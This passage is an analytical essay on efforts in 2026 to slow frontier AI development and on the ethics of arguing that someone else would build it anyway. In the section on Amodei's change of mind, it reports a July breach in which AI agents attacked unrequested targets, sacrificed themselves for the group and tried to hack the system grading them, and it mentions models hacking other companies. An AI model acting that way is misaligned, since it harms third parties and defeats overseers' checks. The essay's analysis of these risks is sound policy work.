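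A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

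Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said only that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, so the company committed to nothing in July. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a good reason for asking early anyway. If nobody prepares, companies and governments may be unable to coordinate when they need to slow down, or may be able to do so only in much worse ways. Still, a company gives up little by endorsing such a letter, so the signatures are stronger evidence about what employees want than about what their employers will do.

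### Why Amodei changed his mind

In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating the most capable AI models like aircraft, with required testing and a government power to block their release. He thought tougher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but that it was too early to design them. By September he was calling on the industry to slow down.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to learn how to align more powerful systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. This is a reasonable argument about technical research, but it leaves out political work. Governments could have used the time to train inspectors,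 pass laws and start negotiations, none of which requires a dangerous model to experiment on.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in the July breach, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar goals could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

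That would be a disaster but not an AI catastrophe, and the timing is one person's guess. The incident better supports the more modest claim that a developer can't assume stronger agents will be harmless just because earlier ones did little damage. It shows that agents can work together towards a goal their developer didn't intend. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

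His plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
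3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Banks are a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside them. The evaluators could tell rivals whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, which is the assurance that players in a stag hunt need. However, the evaluators don't slow anything themselves.

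Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. So companies that wanted to slow down together might need the government's permission.

### Supporters and opponents

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Altman's support had limits. After the July breach, he had said that "we may have to pace" AI development so that society could prepare for what the new models can do. This leaves open when OpenAI would slow down and what it would require of others.

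*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for regulation and that Republicans in Congress followed his lead. In late September he promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution.

The companies also had strong business reasons not to slow down. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI announced a range of products on 29 September that would let AI work more independently. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other companies. A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology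 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly also trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

Investors who pay such prices for an AI company expect it to grow quickly. If it slows down alone, customers can move to a rival within days. Amodei responds that coordinated pacing needn't weaken any company's commercial position, because its competitors would slow down too. That is a good argument for a rule that covers everyone, but for the same reason each company might wait for the rule.

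### A hotline and an accord

When Xi Jinping visited Washington at the end of September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and neither mentioned limits on AI development. Both governments promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also referred to "Super Intelligence", but only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it.

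Trump and Xi don't seem equally worried about AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, criticises the lack of a clear public agenda for the talks. It warns that competition could overshadow them unless both governments match their policies to their stated aims.

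Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a mixed record. In 2020, when Chinese officers feared a surprise American attack, the top American general, Mark Milley, reportedly used a military telephone link to reassure his counterpart. Lawfare says the hotline seems to have helped, but notes that most such calls are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without them. According to logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military plane collided in 2001. The military link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which could be far too slow if AI agents were spreading through computer networks.

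The new channel will help only if both sides answer it quickly and have experts available who understand what has happened. It could then stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and perhaps give the two some practice in believing each other, but it can't slow AI development.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making its commitments compulsory.

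Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both could be right, because the accord makes outside checks a shared expectation but leaves the companies largely in charge of meeting it. A company could carry out every audit it promises and still develop AI as fast as before.

### Paris and the United Nations

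Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

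Those absences matter more than the number of signatures, because an agreement to slow down would do little without the two countries that have the leading AI companies. An agreement to share warnings, by contrast, can be useful even if some countries stay out.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing the risks of AI, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very fast for a treaty, but even the later end of Amodei's estimate of how soon a group of agents might take over the internet falls about two months before Guterres's deadline.

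### What Anthropic did, and what Amodei wants from others

In a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic didn't wait for an accident, and in this respect the delay is a better example of restraint than OpenAI's pause in July.

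Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length is probably a sacrifice for Anthropic, but its effect on the world depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose Anthropic would have finished its next model four weeks before a rival finished an equally good one. If Anthropic starts six weeks late, the rival finishes first, and AI of that quality arrives four weeks later than it otherwise would have. If Anthropic was already behind, the delay has no direct effect on when such AI arrives.

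Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Every leading company would need about nine delays like this one to gain even one year.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. If the new model makes that research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days holds the work up by

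*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

because the old model can continue working in the meantime.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore has little effect on ordinary progress and a larger effect if AI greatly speeds up its own development. If each AI system builds the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. Any such rule needs a good definition of a model that advances the frontier, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

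The waiting period is one of five principles in Amodei's outline for a law covering frontier developers. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit their models to outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. His outline would also let the government block training and internal use, so the law would cover models that a company keeps for its own research.

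The reason to make all this compulsory is that one company can endanger everybody even if the others are careful. Amodei says that nobody should trust big technology companies, presumably including his own, to regulate themselves.

Critics call the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *AI leaders beg* reports that Sacks used the phrase about the November proposals. A leading company may well gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and from a limit on progress that keeps others from catching up. But the rules could still reduce the risk, just as car makers may profit from a safety standard that also saves lives.

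A draft law supports the suspicion more than Amodei's essays do. In October a federal bill written by Anthropic leaked, and AI safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one description of their mood as "viscerally angry". Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The November outline sounds stricter, and Amodei wants states to be free to go beyond federal law in most areas, but an outline leaves open the details that drew the complaints in October.

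### Which steps slowed anything?

| Step in 2026 | Did it depend on rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | Did it slow anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training | No | With difficulty | Yes, at one company |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | It asked for joint tools | It promised no action to check | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Yes, through the evaluators | No |
| US–China talks and incident channel | Yes, both had to agree | Partly, since each side can see whether the other answers | No |
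| White House Accord | Six companies signed together | Partly, through outside evaluators | No |
| Paris Call | Countries and companies signed together | Partly, through testing "where appropriate" | No |
| UN call for a global framework | Yes, many countries would have to agree | There is no framework yet | No |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | No | Perhaps, through its evaluators | Yes, by at least six weeks at one company |
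| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Perhaps, through its evaluators | Slightly at most |
| Amodei's proposed law | It would bind every frontier developer in the country | Yes, if it passed | Not yet |

The only steps that clearly slowed anything were decisions by one company about its own training. The joint steps set up ways to talk, test or report, but did not change the speed of development. The training decisions are evidence that individual companies can hold back for a few weeks, but they are little evidence of whether companies would do so for a year, when they would lose much more.

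Most of the agreements weren't meant to slow AI development, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not doing so. Evaluators and incident reports could make a later agreement easier to trust, but nobody has yet tested that. Meanwhile, a company can cite the agreements, evaluators and reports as signs of caution without slowing down.

Even Anthropic's delay is difficult to verify. An evaluator inside the company can see that a training run hasn't started, but it's harder to know when the run would otherwise have started. Projects often run late for ordinary reasons, and a company could describe such a delay as restraint. Anthropic's next delay would be more convincing if the company announced it in advance and let the evaluators confirm it.

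### Can pausing be infeasible if pacing is necessary?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", yet thinks companies need to slow down. These views are consistent, since companies can slow down without stopping. But his argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first counts against slowing down as well as stopping, because every month of delay gives those states a month to catch up.

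His solution is to slow American companies while making it harder for Chinese ones to catch up. The United States would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting data centres remotely, protect its own companies' secrets, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If this works, American companies can use some of their lead to make their systems safer. But the Chinese government may see these measures as an attempt to hold it back, which could make the global coordination in his September plan harder.

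*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December Amodei said he would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China. He therefore doesn't oppose a pause in all circumstances, and his main objection seems to be that rivals wouldn't keep to it. That is a claim about what the United States and China will do, and better ways of checking compliance could make it false.

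Amodei announced a delay by Anthropic alone, and a week later he also warned against the United States delaying on its own. He could defend this by saying that the country keeps its lead during Anthropic's delay because other American companies keep going. That is probably right, but for the same reason the delay does little to slow the most advanced AI. A delay that slowed American AI as a whole would lose the country its lead, as he warns, unless China slowed down too.

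The difference between pacing and pausing is also smaller than it sounds. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training, but Anthropic put off training a model until it was better prepared, and may do so again. If every company did the same and none felt ready for a year, the result would be hard to tell from a pause.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said so, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was moving too slowly. This suggests that a politician who proposed slowing AI down wouldn't have to persuade most voters that its speed was a problem. It doesn't show how much they would give up, such as earlier medical treatments or a lead over China, for a slower pace.

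The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections and take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI" and that some Republicans might now cooperate on a safety law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a law to slow AI down would probably need either the president's support or many Republican votes.

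## What follows from "someone else would build it anyway"?

Even if Congress never passes a law that binds every AI company, each company and each engineer can still decline to take part. Some justify taking part by saying that somebody else would build it anyway. Politicians have said the same about weapons. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, warning in July 2002 that the result of stopping would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Applied to AI, the argument is:

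1. If I don't build it, somebody else will.
2. The result would be no better than if I had built it, and perhaps worse.
3. So I may build it.

People who make this argument predict that someone else would build it, assume that refusing therefore wouldn't lead to a better result, and conclude that they may build it themselves. The assumption can be wrong even if the prediction is right, for example if the next builder would be more careful or take three years longer. The conclusion also depends on an unstated moral premise, that people may do something whenever refusing wouldn't lead to a better result.

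### The chemist who takes the job

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation 2003). In his example, a scientist is considering a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover points out that almost any wrong could be defended this way, including contract killing, since somebody else will always be willing to do it. Still, he finds the argument hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges actions mainly by their consequences. It matters to other people too, because every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, as MacAskill (2014) holds in writing about career choice.

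Glover distinguishes making very little difference from making none. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, which is a hundred beans. A week later the bandits return with scruples, and each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

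It applies to engineers as well. If a thousand of them together bring dangerous AI forward by a year, each brings it forward by about nine hours on average. But if one of them turns the job down and the company hires someone 95% as good, the refusal delays the project by only about 26 minutes. The bandits couldn't make this excuse, because no one else would have eaten the beans if they hadn't.

People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this helps, because the chemist is proposing only that a chemist may take a job that somebody equally qualified would otherwise take, not that all chemists make weapons. If everyone followed the chemist's rule, the result would be the same as before.

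Glover instead considers the side effects of the choice. If the chemist refuses, he can do more useful research elsewhere, make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, the job may change him. The Online Ethics Center similarly warns that a recruit to a pesticide company may spend years among people who believe in their work and persuade himself that it has to be done. Anthropic can presumably replace Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, but his resignation had the side effect of helping to bring the argument about extinction to a mass audience. Most people have less influence, and Glover admits that side effects won't always justify refusing.

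Timing matters too. An employer may fill a vacancy within weeks, but the next company able to build a new kind of AI might need months or years. In Gan's illustrative model, an extra year of safety research before the danger began almost halved the risk of catastrophe. If the real effect is anything like that, a company greatly increases that risk by building dangerous AI a year before anyone else would have.

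Other people think the chemist should refuse even if refusing changes nothing. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Nobel lecture in which the Russian novelist said that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover's main objection is that refusing to do wrong ourselves may leave other people worse off. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to release nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses for the sake of his own integrity cares too much about it. He adds that we can admire a person's character without agreeing with their decision.

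But the visitor would save nineteen people, while a chemist whose only excuse is that he makes no difference would save nobody. If the result is the same either way, his refusal harms nobody, so even a weak reason against making weapons is enough for him to refuse. Fairness might be one such reason. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover, points out that people who care about fairness think it is wrong to leave your share to others even if the others lose nothing by it. A lab that raced while its rivals held back might deserve this criticism even if it did no damage.

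The argument that someone else would build it anyway gives a weak reason to take part if others would do the job equally well, but a much better one if they would do it worse.

### Hasten it or wait?

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. The historical evidence that full automation will come is weaker than they suggest. But even if it does come, people could also work on something else or try to slow it down. Barnett and colleagues leave out both options, though they accept elsewhere that people can delay a technology.

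They also don't say that other companies would automate the economy badly. They hope to bring the date forward, so their case depends on whether an earlier date would be better. They think it would, because full automation could bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. If so, full automation would be worth hastening even if it weren't inevitable. The prediction that others would do it anyway therefore adds very little to their case.

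Anthropic relies on this argument much more. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, also explains why a company that fears AI builds it. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", they write, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. They call this "a calculated bet".

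The bet differs from the chemist's choice because an AI company that joins the race adds a competitor rather than taking a rival's place. The weapons laboratory has only one vacancy, so if the chemist takes the job, nobody else can.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the careful company. If it joins, it has a one-in-three chance of building powerful AI first, and its AI carries a 10% risk. If its rivals are no more reckless than before, the total risk falls to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry, so that their AI carries a 25% risk, the total is

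1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 25% = 20%,

and the careful company has achieved nothing. If they hurry even more, it has made matters worse. If they instead copy its safety methods and their risk falls to 15%, the total falls to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Anthropic could be far more careful than its rivals and still increase the danger. To defend the bet, it needs evidence that it doesn't speed up the race, or at least that its good influence makes up for doing so.

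Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that the company wanted to work with the most capable models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. To avoid this, the company generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

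Holding Claude back was a real sacrifice. What followed supports the prediction that somebody else would act, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the race to sell chatbots began without Anthropic. But that decision is weak evidence about what Anthropic does now. In 2026 it adopted a waiting period for models that advance the frontier, so it evidently expects to build some. A company with one of the best models puts pressure on its rivals whether or not it publishes its methods. Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, would have to outweigh that pressure, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to tell whether it does.

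The argument from research is also weaker than it was in 2023. If companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Anthropic has promised, people can study the most capable models without working for a company that builds them. However, the evaluators still need the companies' permission.

Even if powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does, governments acting together might still be able to stop it. Anyone who helps build it only because others would do so anyway should therefore welcome a rule that stops everyone. Anthropic's policies partly fit this, since Amodei wants requirements on all frontier developers and would accept a global, verifiable pause. But the company's leaked bill disappointed safety advocates, and a company that benefits from the race has a reason to set demanding conditions for ending it.

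Askell and colleagues write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that the company takes "full responsibility for our actions regardless". They use the prediction that someone else would build AI anyway only to argue that taking part is the better choice, not to escape blame. Someone who agrees with Hans Jonas that nobody may stake the existence of humanity could reject that choice even if it lowered the total risk.

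### Does inevitability excuse anyone?

Drago accuses Mechanize of "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved or damned. Drago argues that if technology is fixed in advance, people who speed up a harmful technology can regard themselves as "blameless". This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks a technology is harmful and helps to build it because it is coming anyway. Inevitability doesn't excuse them, just as the fact that everybody dies eventually doesn't excuse murder. The criticism isn't quite fair to Barnett and colleagues, who aren't asking to be excused, because they think full automation is good.

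Drago also finds it odd that Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks that people who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. But Karl Marx thought that revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and Calvin preached to people whose fate he thought God had already decided.

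The inconsistency is smaller than it looks. Barnett and colleagues can believe that automation is certain to come and still want it sooner. A Calvinist can defend preaching the way Chrysippus defended calling the doctor, by saying that God saves people through preachers. But a company can't easily tell an engineer it is recruiting both that it badly needs her and that her joining makes no difference.

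The pay of the best researchers suggests that companies don't consider them easy to replace. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added another half billion. This is good evidence that a researcher can matter a great deal to one company, but weaker evidence that AI would arrive much later without him, because Meta might pay that much just to get ahead of a rival.

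### Can the belief make itself true?

If a lab speeds up because it expects a rival to race, the rival may speed up in response, which then looks like proof that the first lab was right. Glover calls processes like this spirals. For example, people sell a currency because others are selling it, and as its value falls, still more people sell. He notes that it is often hard to predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, so a small action can matter more than it seems to.

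A small change in one lab's willingness to race can determine whether most of the others race. Imagine ten labs. One will race whatever happens, a second will race if at least one other lab does, a third if at least two others do, and so on up to the tenth, which will race only if all the others do. All ten end up racing. Now suppose the second lab instead waits until two others are racing. Then only the first lab races. But if the second lab wrongly believes that two others have started, it joins in, and all the rest follow.

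The United States raced to build the atomic bomb before Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts that the letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, which set out to beat Germany to the bomb. The prediction that somebody would build the bomb came true because people who wrongly feared that Germany was about to build it did so themselves.

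In 1939, physicists reasonably feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and another country might have built one later in any case. But those who joined the Manhattan Project because of that fear could have reconsidered when the evidence changed. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. An AI developer who takes part because others would build it anyway has the same reason to keep checking whether that is still true.

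In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) finds the fear of falling behind China and Russia the most convincing of the usual arguments for adopting AI, but warns that it can make people overlook the possibility of jointly limiting military AI. If each side assumes talks will fail, neither will try very hard, and the talks will probably fail.

Expectations can also slow a race. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes this as a sign of a growing consensus in the industry. Companies that believe their rivals will slow down have less reason to hurry. The delay Anthropic announced in November made such slowdowns a little easier to believe in.

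The belief that AI is inevitable might also come true by weakening opposition. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave voters different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. In the study, published in 2002, Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they thought it more likely, even if they opposed him. People who supported neither party didn't change their ratings in this way. Kay and colleagues argue that people with a stake in an outcome come to accept it before it happens.

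Kristin Laurin found in 2018 that people do this even more once the outcome arrives. She studied San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, Ontario's new limits on smoking and Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. People's attitudes to the bottle ban and to Trump became more favourable almost as soon as the ban took effect and Trump took office, too soon for most of them to have learned much from experience. They seem to have rationalised what they now had to live with.

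Neither study was about AI, and the voters and residents had far less control over the outcome than an AI company has over its own work. But if the effect carries over, people may come to like AI more because they have been told it is unavoidable, without learning whether it is good for them. The effect can't be overwhelming, since Americans have heard for years that AI is inevitable and most still think it is developing too fast. Laurin's results suggest that attitudes may soften more after AI has changed people's jobs or schools than before, which would be a reason to ask people what they want beforehand.

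### Who gains from calling it inevitable?

Some critics think talk of inevitability is mainly a way to claim power. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls it "politics masked as predictions". In this account, the people building AI warn of a dangerous superintelligence and so become humanity's "reluctant guardians", who need huge investments and little regulation. Warehouse workers whom software constantly monitors get less attention, O'Sullivan argues. Quartz similarly reads Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a way to present Anthropic as the only company that worries openly.

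*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) makes the most detailed case, by comparing an essay by Sam Altman with one by Amodei, both from the autumn of 2024. Barkett finds that each writer denies being a prophet but predicts the future anyway, presents very powerful AI as the next step in history, admits some risks within an optimistic story, and implies that companies like his own are indispensable. Barkett adds that such predictions attract money, talent and public acceptance, which make them more likely to come true. Futures in which somebody else leads AI development, or in which it goes more slowly, hardly appear in the essays.

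The argument for careful developers at the frontier clearly includes the claim to be indispensable. O'Sullivan's remark about regulation fits Amodei less well, because he has since proposed letting the government block training. Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei, as competitors, have good reasons to sound different, so their similarities probably come from their companies' shared position. That may be partly right, but two essays are very little evidence. Altman and Amodei might also agree because both had seen models improve steadily with more computing power and data.

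Barkett deliberately doesn't ask whether the predictions are accurate. This is reasonable in a study of rhetoric, but it means the study can't show that they are false. A company may profit from saying that AI is inevitable, as Eisikovits points out, and still be right. But the profit motive weakens the company's word as evidence. If a chief executive would predict powerful AI whether or not it was coming, we learn nothing from the prediction itself and have to look at how the systems perform.

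Critics have motives too. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2024) notes that investors like confident promises about technology, and that funders and newspapers reward confident warnings. If a motive were enough to refute a prediction, both sides would be wrong. In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, the heads of AI companies did better than the superforecasters, who had far less to gain.

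That record is about what AI can do, and the same executives have no comparable record on whether anyone could stop or redirect it. The answer depends partly on their own decisions, so a chief executive who says that nobody can slow down may partly be stating what the company intends to do.

Ordinary people can also change how they use a technology. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which had come to seem an unavoidable part of teenage life. As evidence grew that social media was harming some teenagers' mental health, school districts across the United States began to ban phones. The bans changed where children use phones without stopping anyone from making them. That may be enough for a technology that is dangerous mainly because of how people use it, but not for an AI system that could escape from the company that built it before anyone else had used it.
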